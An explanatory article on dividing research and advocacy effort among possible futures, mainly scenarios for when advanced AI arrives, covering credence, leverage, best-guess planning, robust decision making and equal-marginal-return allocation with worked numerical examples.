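# Dividing Research and Advocacy Effort Among Possible Futures

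## The problem of dividing effort among possible futures

A group preparing for an uncertain future has a limited number of researchers and advocates, and limited money, so it has to decide how much work to devote to each possible future. Several futures are credible, and the work that would help most in one may do little good in another. The portfolio approach divides the work among the credible futures. A future gets more work if it is more probable or if work can achieve more there, and less once additional work on it achieves little. The common alternative is to plan only for the most likely future.

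The problem arises for any danger whose timing is unknown. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a topic page on the EA Forum, uses climate change as an example. The forum serves effective altruism, a movement of people who try to put their time and money where they do the most good. If climate change does great damage within the next decade, the likely cause is an unforeseen feedback effect. Over a longer period, gradual warming from industrial emissions matters more. A group preparing for sudden feedbacks would study and lobby for different things from a group preparing for gradual warming. Most of the writing on the problem, though, is about when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive, as are most of the worked examples.

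### Scenarios, credences and leverage

A scenario is one of several distinct ways the future could go, described concretely enough to plan for. A person or group's credence in a scenario is the probability they give it. Effort is whatever the group can direct, including money and the time of researchers and advocates. A community's portfolio of work is how it divides its total effort among the scenarios.

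In a talk on AI strategy, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, roughly defined leverage as the effect that a year of someone's best work would have on the outcome if a given scenario came about (Cotton-Barratt, 2017). Because this definition assumes the scenario happens, it keeps leverage separate from credence, and an improbable scenario can still offer great leverage. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines the term in nearly the same way but also includes how good the future would be once the danger has passed. Two people who agree on how much a year of work would lower some risk can therefore still disagree about its leverage.

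Expected value combines credence and leverage. It is the average of an action's possible results, each weighted by its probability. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay on planning under uncertainty about AI. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, print it and wait for readers. He puts the chance that AI transforms the world within those five years at about one in five, in which case the book comes too late. If a book that arrives in time is worth 100 units and a late one is worth nothing, the book's expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 units. A quicker project certain to be worth 70 units would be less risky but have a lower expected value.

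To compare work aimed at two different scenarios, one needs both quantities for each. Cotton-Barratt (2017), in *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, a set of slides from earlier the same year, wrote the comparison as a product. For scenarios A and B, with credences *p* and leverages *L*:

value of work on A ÷ value of work on B = (*p*<sub>A</sub> ÷ *p*<sub>B</sub>) × (*L*<sub>A</sub> ÷ *L*<sub>B</sub>)

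If an early scenario is a quarter as probable as a late one, a year of work aimed at the early one must achieve four times as much to have the same expected value. The formula assumes that work is useless outside the scenario it aims at, and that leverage stays the same however many people work on that scenario. Neither assumption is quite true, and much of the theory of portfolios tries to correct for them.

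### Where the idea came from

In finance, a portfolio is the set of assets an investor holds, and the investor must decide how much money to put into each. Companies adopted the term for their research and development. Wallace and Rafols (2015), in *Research portfolios in science policy*, describe how public funding agencies and large scientific institutions then adopted it too. They find that it remains ill-defined there because the research aims to benefit society rather than make money. Planning for possible futures has the same difficulty. An investor can add up returns in money every year, but a community that prepares for four scenarios will see at most one of them happen, and has no market price by which to value its work on the other three.

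Researchers working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) came to think about portfolios by asking when different kinds of work should be done. Ord had earlier asked which kinds of labour are worth more when done early and which when done late. He favoured an early emphasis on setting the field's course, self-improvement and growth, with much of the direct work left for later. That order works well if a group knows roughly when the danger will come. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015), a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, considers the case where the group does not know. Some of the direct work may then have to be done now, because the danger could come soon.

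Cotton-Barratt's report split the arrival of human-level AI into two scenarios: "soon", meaning within twenty years, and "later", meaning twenty to seventy years away. He left out the possibility that it would take longer than seventy years or never arrive, reasoning that present work would then matter less. For the early scenario, he favoured direct attempts at the technical problem, perhaps with bold assumptions about what the AI would look like, so that at least some cases were solved. For the later one, he favoured slower approaches, such as encouraging more people to take up careers in the field, which could take decades to produce results. He proposed "a portfolio of separate efforts aimed at these different scenarios" rather than neglecting one or seeking a single strategy that handled both well. Two small mathematical models supported his argument that work on the early scenario,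 though it was less likely, deserved more attention than it was getting.

A grant of $119,670 followed, for a project to model these trade-offs and estimate the quantities involved. In *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, a profile of the project, Kumar (2016) wrote that with five years to go, researchers should perhaps do only the most essential safety work, such as making AI systems more transparent, while thirty years would leave room for theory. Cotton-Barratt's slides from January 2017 opened with the question "What portfolio of work do we want?"

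Effective altruists were adopting the word "portfolio" in the same year, in a somewhat different sense. MacAskill (2017), in a keynote at the movement's San Francisco conference, urged its members to do good as a coordinated community rather than as separate individuals. The EA Newsletter of September 2017 called this a "portfolio approach" and explained why it had become timely. When the movement had only a handful of members, each had to ask what they could do that would achieve the most. Once it had thousands, it had room for specialists and people who took risks, and it made more sense to judge each person's choice by what it added to the whole. Cotton-Barratt's 2017 talk combined this sense of a portfolio, which divides work among people, with his own, which divides it among possible futures, and most later writing takes both for granted.

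### Four scenarios for the arrival of advanced AI

The talk replaced the two scenarios of 2015 with four. Cotton-Barratt counted from 2017, so his borders fall at about 2027, 2042 and 2077.

If radically transformative AI is 0 to 10 years away, the people who will matter most are probably already in place, or we can make an educated guess about who they will be. There is no time to complete a computer science degree and then a doctorate in machine learning before starting research. Useful work will come from people who already have some influence, and from anyone who can go to them and ask what help they need. Cotton-Barratt conceded that many people may have no meaningful way to take part in this scenario, even if they take its probability seriously.

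With 10 to 25 years, people can build careers, found institutions and academic fields, interest others in the questions they think important, and develop ideas at a reasonable pace. Building networks becomes worthwhile, because a person without influence today may have it by the time it matters.

On a timescale of 25 to 60 years, many of the people who now lead the relevant fields will be retiring, and the fields may have changed their basic assumptions more than once, so detailed plans are no longer useful. For this timescale, Cotton-Barratt advised building things "right rather than quickly" by laying sound foundations for the technical study of how to make systems do what people want, and for the study of governance, which covers who should develop AI and who ends up controlling what it produces.

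Beyond 60 years, something else will quite likely have transformed society first, and hardly anyone can say what the problems will be. He matched this scenario with building broad institutions that make future people better able to find out what is true and act on it. He thought the effective altruism community might be one such institution. He also thought planners looking this far ahead should put more resources into major changes other than AI.

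The reasoning behind the two distant scenarios is partly that people closer to the event will see the concrete problems better than anyone can now, so those problems are best left to them. People today are better placed than their successors to start work whose benefits compound over time.

Cotton-Barratt called the scenarios cartoons, and he matched work to them by judgement, without data on the past results of such work. The matching held up reasonably well, though, when Forethought did a similar exercise in January 2026 with much nearer dates and put the work in much the same order. Detailed plans that use existing techniques look best if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. Outreach to school and university students and support for junior politicians, who need years to rise, make far more sense if that happens in 2035 or 2045. In both exercises, the matching depends mostly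 on how long a kind of work takes to produce results compared with how much time is left.

### Where to draw the borders

Dividing the future into four scenarios is a simplification, because uncertainty about a date is spread smoothly over years. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged this but gave practical reasons for the division. Separate scenarios are easier to discuss and picture, and they let a planner ask what he or she would actually do with a given amount of time. Some opportunities can be noticed only at that level of detail. For example, a planner who thinks about AI "at some point in the future" would miss an official who needs advice this year.

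The price is that the borders are partly arbitrary, and different writers have drawn them in very different places.

| Source | Event | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt, 2015 report | Human-level AI | Within 20 years; 20 to 70 years |
| Cotton-Barratt, 2017 talk | Radically transformative AI | 0–10 years; 10–25; 25–60; more than 60 |
| Forethought, 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | By the end of 2027; of 2035; of 2045 |
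| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | The current US presidential term; the next; the one after; later |

The dates changed because the forecasts changed. The events being forecast also differ, and none is precisely defined. Ord chooses the point when AI dramatically changes the world, because most plans need to produce results before then.

Ord's last row shows how the choice of dividing lines can change which scenario is most likely. He takes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI early, and divides it by presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything beyond. The next term is the most likely scenario. Dividing the same forecast in two at the end of the current term makes "later" the most likely scenario, at 72%, while dividing it at the end of the next term makes "sooner" the most likely, at 63%. A group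 that plans for whichever scenario is most likely would therefore change its plan depending on where the lines were drawn, even though Kokotajlo's opinion stayed the same.

A portfolio is less exposed to this, but not immune. If planners worked out credence and leverage year by year, the scenario labels would not affect the total. In practice they judge whole scenarios, and people tend to divide things evenly among the options they see. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found that the way options were grouped changed how people divided money among beneficiaries and pleasant experiences among future periods. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* describes the same weakness in probability judgements, a pull towards the "ignorance prior", which gives every listed category an equal chance. A committee that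 divides its budget equally between "early" and "late" gives early AI half. If someone splits "early" into two scenarios, an equal division gives early AI two thirds, with no new evidence about AI.

Cotton-Barratt defended his 2015 border on the grounds that the best strategies seemed to change there. He called it "somewhat arbitrary" and invited readers to move it, since the structure of the analysis would stay the same. A usable rule is to put borders only where the work would change. The rule also helps decide which uncertainties deserve scenarios. Besides the date, the slides list many others, including how many groups will be developing AI, whether governments or companies will lead, and what technology the first such systems will use. Nobody can plan separately for every combination, but an uncertainty deserves scenarios if the group would do different work depending on the answer.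 The date qualifies, because the work would clearly differ if it were five years away rather than fifty.

The slides separate this from the question of which things a group should try to change. A group should try to change something only if the group can affect it, it matters to the outcome, and the group knows which direction is good. Cotton-Barratt thought the amount of well-directed safety work met these conditions but the date of AI's arrival did not. He therefore takes the probabilities of different arrival dates as given and designs his portfolio to prepare for those dates. People who campaign to slow AI down disagree with him and treat the probabilities as partly something to change.

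### A planner, a funder and a person

Three kinds of decision-maker need to be considered separately, rather than as a single "group", because the right answer for one can be wrong for another.

A single planner who controls the whole budget can choose the entire split. Suppose a community has 100 researchers, and the best portfolio puts 30 of them on early AI, but only 20 work on it now. The planner would move ten more people to it. No community that has written about this problem has such a planner, but the planner's answer is still worth knowing. Cotton-Barratt in effect asked people to work it out when he asked them to discuss credences, leverage and the ideal portfolio together.

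A funder with only a tenth of the money is adding its grants to what everybody else is doing, so it has to look at the gap between the present portfolio and the best one. In the example, it might reasonably put everything into early AI. Its own grants would be lopsided, but they would bring the total closer to balance. This only works if the funder knows what the others are doing and they aren't already moving to fill the same gap.

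An individual usually cannot split a career into percentages. One person's choice barely changes the community's total, while their skills and position matter a great deal. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that leverage over early scenarios varies especially widely between people. Someone who already advises the right official may have a lot of it, while a first-year student may have almost none.

The kind of resource matters as well as the amount. For reducing the risk that AI systems seize control from humans, Forethought sees the most leverage in scenarios two to ten years away, with direct work at the near end and money at the far end. Experienced researchers can start tomorrow, but tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well until there are new projects and trained people to absorb them. Forethought says it is not very confident in its methods or conclusions, but if it is right, a donor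 and a researcher who assign the same probabilities to these scenarios should still aim at different years.

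## Why planning for the most likely future falls short

Best-guess planning means picking the most likely scenario and treating it as certain. A group could instead do only what helps in every scenario, put all its effort into the scenario where credence multiplied by leverage is highest, or divide its work among the scenarios. Cotton-Barratt discussed all four approaches in his 2017 talk and recommended dividing the work.

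An invented example shows how much the rules can differ. A group has ten years of one person's work to spend on a danger that will come either early (credence 40%) or late (60%). If the danger comes early, each of the first five years of work aimed at the early scenario brings 10 units of benefit, and each further year brings 3. If it comes late, each of the first five years of work aimed at the late scenario brings 6 units, and each further year brings 3. Work aimed at the wrong scenario brings no benefit. The group can also do general work, which brings 2.5 units a year in either case.

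| Rule | Use of the ten years | Benefit if early | Benefit if late | Expected benefit | Expected benefit if returns never fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely scenario | All on late | 0 | 45 | 27 | 36 |
| Only what helps in every scenario | All general | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Highest credence × leverage | All on early | 65 | 0 | 26 | 40 |
| A mix | Five on each | 50 | 30 | 38 | 38 |

Nobody has measured the real quantities for any danger of this kind, and the gaps would change with different numbers. The example shows what each rule leaves out.

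### The most likely scenario

Cotton-Barratt objected that planning for the most likely future leaves out leverage, which is how much the work would achieve if that future came about. In the example, the late danger is more likely, but the first year of work on the early danger is worth more. The early danger has a probability of 0.4 and the work would achieve 10 units if it occurred, giving an expected value of 0.4 × 10 = 4 units. For the late danger, the expected value is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 units.

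Planning for the most likely future also leaves out most of the probability whenever no scenario has a majority. Ord made this point in March 2026 using Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will transform the world, divided by US presidential term. The next term is the most likely, but it has only a 35% chance, so a group that plans for it ignores the other 65%. Under this forecast, there is a 28% chance that AI transforms the world before the plan is ready. There is also a 37% chance that it happens after the next term, in which case the group has passed up slower work that would have had time to produce results.

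Choosing a single year is even worse. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to become as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. He thought it was as likely as not to happen by 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who heard all this would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, and that this conclusion would be a better summary than "four years".

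Newspapers have already confused Kokotajlo's most likely year with his median. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed story of AI's near future, 2027 was their single most likely year and their medians were later. Many readers took the story for a firm prediction. Several newspapers then announced a delay by comparing Kokotajlo's old most likely year with a newer median, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he directs. Ord expects people to write off the whole community if 2027 passes without incident.

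### What has happened to the forecast since

Kokotajlo's forecast has changed a lot since Ord used it. In January 2026, his median was December 2030. In April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it about a year and a half earlier, and in August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it slightly earlier again.

The large change came in November. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because its own AI was helping. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave the milestone in Ord's example a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. According to a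 reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo's own estimate as of August was 23% by the end of 2027.

The current presidential term runs until January 2029, a year beyond that date, so it has very probably overtaken the next term as the most likely. A group that followed best-guess planning in March would have put everyone to work on 2029–2033, and would now have to move everyone to the current term with little more than two years of it left. If, for simplicity, a group of 100 people had instead divided itself in proportion to the March credences, 28 of them would already be working on the current term. If that term's credence is now 60%, another 32 would have to move.

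Such swings have happened before. According to the project's record, Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2030 in late 2020, and 2027 from the end of 2022 until early 2025, after which it drifted back to the end of 2030. Some of those figures are reconstructions, and the event he was forecasting changed a little over time. Still, a planner who had followed his best guess would have started and abandoned several strategies. Each might have been reasonable given the evidence at the time, but people can't rebuild institutions and careers every two years.

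The November forecast may be wrong too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind METR's estimate, so outsiders mostly cannot check it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that real research tasks are much messier than test tasks, and that AI can reliably finish only far shorter tasks than the well-known forecasts imply. The forecast is also conditional. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, and it admits that it had not been clear about this before. A planner has to account for the chance that governments or companies slow things down, which shifts some of the probability to later dates.

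Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below one half. He concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes 2027 and has no fallback in case events take longer. This conclusion would hold for a fairly wide range of probabilities. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, which would still be planning around a best guess, just a different one.

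### Only what helps in every scenario

Cotton-Barratt called it a bad strategy to ignore these unstable forecasts and do things that look good whenever the danger comes, since the best opportunities may be visible only to someone planning for a particular scenario. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that detailed scenarios are also worth writing because they give others something concrete to dispute or build on, and help those who find them convincing decide what to work on first.

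The rule also excludes good bets. A group that insisted on success in every scenario would reject Ord's plan to write his book, because the book fails if AI transforms the world first. The group would choose the quicker project despite its lower expected value.

The rule is wrong to say "only". General work has a place in most good portfolios. In the example, it produces 2.5 units a year, less than each of the first five years of work on either scenario but more than any year after that. A group with fifteen years of work to allocate instead of ten should therefore put five into early work, five into late work and five into general work. How much general work a community needs depends on how quickly it runs out of good opportunities aimed at particular scenarios.

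### The highest product of credence and leverage

Putting all effort into the scenario where credence times leverage is highest uses both of the right quantities, but in the example it does slightly worse than best-guess planning. The group compares 4 with 3.6 and gives all ten years to the early scenario. That is the right choice for the first year, but the last five years go to work with an expected value of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 units a year, while work worth 3.6 goes undone.

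Cotton-Barratt conceded that the rule should in theory lead to the right result if everyone does the analysis properly and updates as others act. Suppose ten people, each with one year to give, choose in turn and can see what the others have done. The first five pick early work, which brings 4 units each. The sixth sees that early work would now bring only 1.2 units and picks late work, which brings 3.6. The remaining four do the same. The group ends up with the best mix without anyone planning it.

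If the ten choose at the same time, or can't see one another's choices, each compares 4 with 3.6 and all ten go to early work. Cotton-Barratt added that leverage varies even for one person. He had known people who had different opportunities to help depending on whether AI came soon or late. For them, a single multiplication would be misleading, because the answer depends on which opportunities they compare.

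In practice, the difference between this rule and a deliberate mix depends on information. This is why Cotton-Barratt wanted people to discuss their estimates, since each person's estimates help inform the others.

### What the argument for a mix depends on

The argument has four premises: several scenarios are credible, the best work differs between them, leverage differs between them, and returns diminish. Each premise supports a different part of the conclusion, and that part fails if the premise is false.

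Best-guess planning would be correct if only one scenario were credible. For example, if the late danger were certain, ten years of late work would bring 45 units and the even split only 30.

If the same work were best in every credible scenario, the group's uncertainty about the date would not affect what it did. It could follow the rule "only what helps in every scenario" without excluding anything worth doing. Some decisions, such as whether researchers should share their results, don't require a forecast, but whether to fund doctorates depends heavily on the date.

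A group facing diminishing returns would do best to divide its effort even if a year of work achieved equally much in every scenario. Differences in leverage are the reason the division should depart from the probabilities, sometimes giving less likely scenarios the larger share. Without those differences, the more likely scenario would get priority. Two people can therefore both favour a portfolio and still disagree sharply about what should be in it.

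Without diminishing returns, expected value gives no reason to divide effort. If every year of early work brought 10 units, as in the last column of the table, putting all ten years there would yield an expected 40 units, against 38 for the even split. The case for dividing effort therefore depends on whether returns fall and how fast, which are questions for mathematics and measurement. Returns can be expected to fall because a sensible group takes its best opportunities first. For instance, only so many officials want advice this year. But in a very young field, returns may rise for a while, because a second researcher gives the first someone to discuss ideas and check results with. A group too small to get past that stage in two scenarios might do better to choose one.

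All four premises also rest on the assumption that the group wants the highest expected benefit. A group that is averse to risk, or that wants to minimise regret, may choose a different mix.

### How sure can anyone be about the date?

The premise that several scenarios are credible is the most disputed, particularly by people who feel sure of an early or a late date. Ord defends it by arguing that nearly everyone should have "broad timelines", a probability distribution over arrival dates that runs from a few years to many decades. His own median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred.

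Ord argues first that informed people disagree too much for a narrow range to be reasonable. Someone who confidently expects AI within three years must think it very unlikely that equally capable people with later dates are seeing things more clearly, although between equals that should happen about half the time. Many of these people also come from other fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all their evidence. His second argument is that many experts have broad distributions themselves. He cites surveys of thousands of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which the combined 80% ranges stretch from years to centuries. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave a 25% chance that AI able to do nine tenths of knowledge-work jobs would arrive by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

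The second argument is hard to dispute as a description. The first is weaker because it only applies among forecasters who are equally well informed. If one forecaster has seen evidence that the others haven't, their disagreement is a poor reason for that forecaster to widen the range. The METR researchers who spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic could claim to have seen such evidence. Some of the apparent disagreement also comes from different definitions of the event, as Ord acknowledges, and the opinions of people who read the same blogs aren't independent evidence. The range he recommends should narrow as good evidence arrives, but so far it hasn't narrowed enough to weaken the case for a portfolio. Even the November forecast, from some of the most confident people in the debate, puts between a third and two thirds of the probability after 2027.

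A broad distribution also explains why informed people can seem to contradict each other when they don't. People worried about AI say it could transform the world within a few years. More conservative observers say ten or twenty years is more likely. Ord believes both claims, and both follow from his distribution.

Ord warns of two ways in which policymakers misuse this uncertainty. One is to believe whichever credible date they like best. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because some experts find that credible too. The mayor has picked the convenient answer without even making a best guess. The town needs an evacuation plan for an eruption next year, and perhaps also lava barriers, which take longer to build but would help if the eruption is ten years away.

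The other misuse is to wait until the uncertainty is resolved. Waiting is often sensible, since information can be worth more than a head start. But Ord objects that the uncertainty here is very unlikely to be resolved until the events are upon us, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. What happened in November partly supports him. Important evidence arrived before the event, so it wasn't foolish to expect some. But it left the date open, and anyone who had waited for it since March had lost eight months that now look more valuable than they did then.

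### When nobody can agree on the probabilities

A more fundamental objection is that no one can assign well-founded probabilities to these futures. Analysts speak of deep uncertainty when the people concerned do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them. On this view, Kokotajlo's 35% expresses a feeling rather than a well-founded estimate, and a portfolio based on it is equally unreliable.

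Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed robust decision making for such situations. The method begins with a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts use a computer model to test the plan against many plausible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, then revise and retest it. They often add steps that the decision-maker will take only if certain warning signs appear. They aim for a plan that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best plan for any of them. Water agencies in the American West have used the method to plan for uncertain supplies.

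Robust decision making is less strict than the rule of doing only what helps in every scenario, because it tests the plan as a whole. A plan can be robust even if half of its parts turn out to be useless. In the table, the even split yields at least 30 units whichever danger comes, more than general work does in either case, so an analyst could recommend it without using any probabilities.

The two approaches recommend different plans when a disaster is improbable. If credence in the early danger fell to 5%, maximising expected value would mean spending all ten years on late work, which would bring no benefit if the early danger came. An analyst who required at least 20 units of benefit in both cases would keep two years of early work and give up nearly 5 units of expected benefit. Whether that is prudent or wasteful depends on how bad the neglected outcome would be, as well as how likely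 it is.

A defender of credences can reply that a group relies on them even if it doesn't write them down. A community that spends nothing on early AI acts as if it thought early AI very improbable, or thought nothing could be done about it. Dividing the money equally doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends on how the group has listed its scenarios. It is better to state the credences so that people can criticise them.

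The numbers also don't need to be precise. In the example, the even split is the best use of ten years for any credence in the early danger between 25% and about 58%. Committee members whose credences differ but all fall within that range can still agree on what to do. A useful procedure is to find the credence at which the plan would change, and then debate only whether the right credence is above or below it. RAND's analysts do something similar when they search for the conditions under which a plan fails.

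The objection applies more strongly to estimates of leverage. Forecasts of AI's arrival have a limited track record, trends to extrapolate, and critics who check the calculations. Estimates of what a year of advocacy would achieve in 2035 have almost none of these. The case for the even split holds if early work achieves a third less than the group assumed, but not if it achieves half as much, and an error that large would not be surprising. When leverage is this uncertain, it makes sense to test a portfolio against many assumptions, as RAND does, as well as calculate its expected value.

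### When a best guess is enough

Best-guess planning is still right when one scenario is close to certain, though how close depends on what else the group could be doing. In the example, the group should spend all ten years on the late danger once its credence in that scenario passes five in six. Below that, general work or early work is a better use of the last few years. The threshold would be higher if work on an unlikely scenario achieved much more. At a credence of 95%, the remaining scenario would need nineteen times the leverage to match the likely one. Neither Kokotajlo's 35% for a single term nor the November figures come near these levels.

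Planning around a best guess also does no harm when the work is equally useful in every future. A group translating a textbook, for example, can assume any date if the textbook would be just as useful whichever date turns out to be right.

The choice is harder when a group has a single project that can't be divided. A town that can afford only one sea wall, for example, has to build it to one height, and half a wall is useless, so it can't spread its effort even if several scenarios are credible. It should still compare credence times leverage for each scenario, because the project may achieve little in the most likely one. Planning for the most likely scenario is right only if the project would do about equally well in each scenario it could be designed for.

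Many projects inside a larger portfolio are indivisible in this way. Cotton-Barratt advised planning most of them with one main scenario in mind, partly because this forces people to check that the work would be needed in some possible future. That scenario need not be the most likely one. A team of four could be right to spend three years preparing for a scenario it gives a 15% chance, if the other teams have the remaining 85% covered.

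## Diminishing returns and the best split of effort

In the ten-year example, returns fell only once, after the fifth year of work on a scenario, so the best mix was easy to see. If returns fall a little with every unit of work, a planner needs a rule for when to switch from one scenario to another. Economics has a standard rule for this, because dividing a budget among several uses poses the same problem.

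### The equal-marginal-return rule

Suppose a planner has 100 units of work to divide among three scenarios, in which a danger comes early, in the middle of the period, or late. Their probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. For each scenario, *p* is the probability, *x* is the amount of work aimed at it, and *f*(*x*) describes how the benefit grows as work is added. Everything else that makes work in a scenario worth more or less, including how much is at stake, goes into a single number, *v*. The planner wants to make this sum as large as possible:

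*p*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub>*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub>*f*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + *p*<sub>3</sub>*v*<sub>3</sub>*f*(*x*<sub>3</sub>)

The three amounts of work must add up to 100. The calculation leaves out risk aversion and counts work only in the scenario it is meant for.

One more unit of work in a scenario adds *p* × *v* × *f*′(*x*), where *f*′(*x*) is the marginal return, or the slope of *f*. If that product is larger in the middle scenario than in the early one, moving a unit of work from early to middle raises the total. Under diminishing returns, the move also narrows the gap, because the marginal return falls in the middle scenario and rises in the early one. The planner can keep moving work this way until *p* × *v* × *f*′(*x*) is equal in every scenario that receives work. A scenario should receive nothing if even its first unit would add less than this common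 value.

With equal stakes (*v* = 1 throughout) and square-root returns, four times the work brings twice the benefit. If the planner starts with an equal split, about 33 units each, one more unit would add 0.043 to the score if spent on the middle scenario, 0.026 on the late one and 0.017 on the early one. The planner should therefore move work to the middle scenario until one more unit would add the same amount, 0.031, in all three. This happens at about 11 units for early, 66 for middle and 24 for late (rounded). This best split scores 6.2, compared with 5.8 for the equal split and 5.0 for best-guess planning, which puts all 100 units on the middle scenario.

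### How the split depends on the speed of the fall

A convenient family of cases has marginal returns that fall as *x*<sup>−*k*</sup>. Doubling the work in a scenario then divides the marginal return by 2<sup>*k*</sup>, so a larger *k* means a faster fall. Setting *p* × *v* × *x*<sup>−*k*</sup> equal in all scenarios gives the best division:

each scenario's share is proportional to (*p* × *v*)<sup>1/*k*</sup>

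Returns are logarithmic when *k* = 1. Each doubling of the work then halves the marginal return and adds the same benefit as the previous doubling. The best shares are proportional to *p* × *v*, so with equal stakes they match the probabilities, 20/50/30. If the stakes in the early scenario were twice as high, its weight would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 and the best split would be about 33/42/25.

With square-root returns, *k* = 0.5 and the exponent 1/*k* is 2, so the planner squares the probabilities before dividing the work. This gives the likeliest scenario a share larger than its probability. With *k* = 2, the planner takes square roots, and the split is about 26/42/32. The first few units in each scenario then do most of the good, so supplying them in every scenario is worthwhile. The split approaches equal thirds as *k* grows, while returns stop diminishing as *k* shrinks towards zero and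 all the work goes to the middle scenario.

Small errors in *k* lower the score only slightly. If returns follow the square root but a planner assumes they are logarithmic and splits the work 20/50/30, the plan scores 6.07, compared with 6.16 for the best split.

These formulas make the very first work in a scenario infinitely valuable per unit, so every scenario gets some effort, even one with a probability of one in a thousand. A planner should not take this literally, because the first units of real work have limited value. For example, if the marginal return is 1/(50 + *x*), which still gives logarithmic returns once *x* is large, the best split of the 100 units is 0/75/25. The early scenario gets nothing, although its probability is one in five.

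### Counting the work of others

If other people are also working on these scenarios, the planner has to apply the rule to everyone's combined effort. Suppose returns are logarithmic and others have supplied nothing for the early scenario, 60 units for the middle one and 20 for the late one. The planner's 100 units bring the total to 180, which should be split 36/90/54. Subtracting what others have supplied leaves 36/30/34 for the planner. The middle scenario is the most likely but gets the least new work, because others have already supplied 60 of its 90 units.

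This is the arithmetic behind the advice to favour neglected problems, and it depends heavily on *k*:

| *k* | Best split of 100 units if nobody else contributes | Best split if others supply 0/60/20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2/87/11 | 4/96/0 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 11/66/24 | 19/58/23 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 20/50/30 | 36/30/34 |
| 2 | 26/42/32 | 47/15/38 |

Neglectedness matters more when returns fall faster. If returns fall slowly, 60 units of other people's work hardly reduce the value of the next unit, so the likeliest scenario should still get most of the planner's effort.

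Sometimes others have already given a scenario more than its share. If they had given the middle scenario 150 units, its share of the new total under logarithmic returns would be only 135. The planner cannot take their work away, so the planner's 100 units all go to the other two scenarios, 48 to early and 52 to late.

The relevant total includes work that others will do before the scenario arrives. A planner therefore has to forecast this total and guess whether others will react to new work. Cotton-Barratt assumed in his calculations that other funders would not react, which he thought was approximately right in the very short term. In the medium term, new work may attract more people to a problem, and in the long term other funders may move elsewhere because the best opportunities have gone.

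### Why returns might be logarithmic

The formula is simplest when *k* = 1, and Cotton-Barratt's 2014 essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives a theoretical argument that *k* is often close to 1. The argument is about problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they cannot estimate even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or proving the Goldbach conjecture about prime numbers.

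He assumes that work on such a problem achieves nothing until it reaches a threshold, at which point the problem is completely solved. For a planner who knew the threshold, returns would be zero and then jump, rather than diminish smoothly. Returns are smooth because the planner doesn't know where the threshold is.

Cotton-Barratt's rough test of that ignorance is that no tenfold range of difficulty, such as 100 to 1,000 researcher-years, should hold more than 30% of the probability. If a problem passes the test, he proposes spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, between the lowest difficulty that seems plausible (*a*) and the highest (*b*). Then:

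chance of success by the time *z* units of work are done = ln(*z* ÷ *a*) ÷ ln(*b* ÷ *a*)

extra chance from one more unit = 1 ÷ (*z* × ln(*b* ÷ *a*))

For example, suppose a problem might take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. That range spans four orders of magnitude, so each tenfold increase in work adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 researcher-years therefore adds no more to the chance of success than going from 10 to 20, but takes a thousand times as much additional work.

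If researchers have spent 1,000 researcher-years on this problem without solving it, they can rule out the lower half of the range. All the remaining probability then lies in the upper half, so the next researcher-year has a 0.022% chance of success, twice what the planner would have calculated for it at the outset. From that point, returns to further work are again logarithmic, and the 1,000 failed years count as work already supplied, just like the work of others in the table above.

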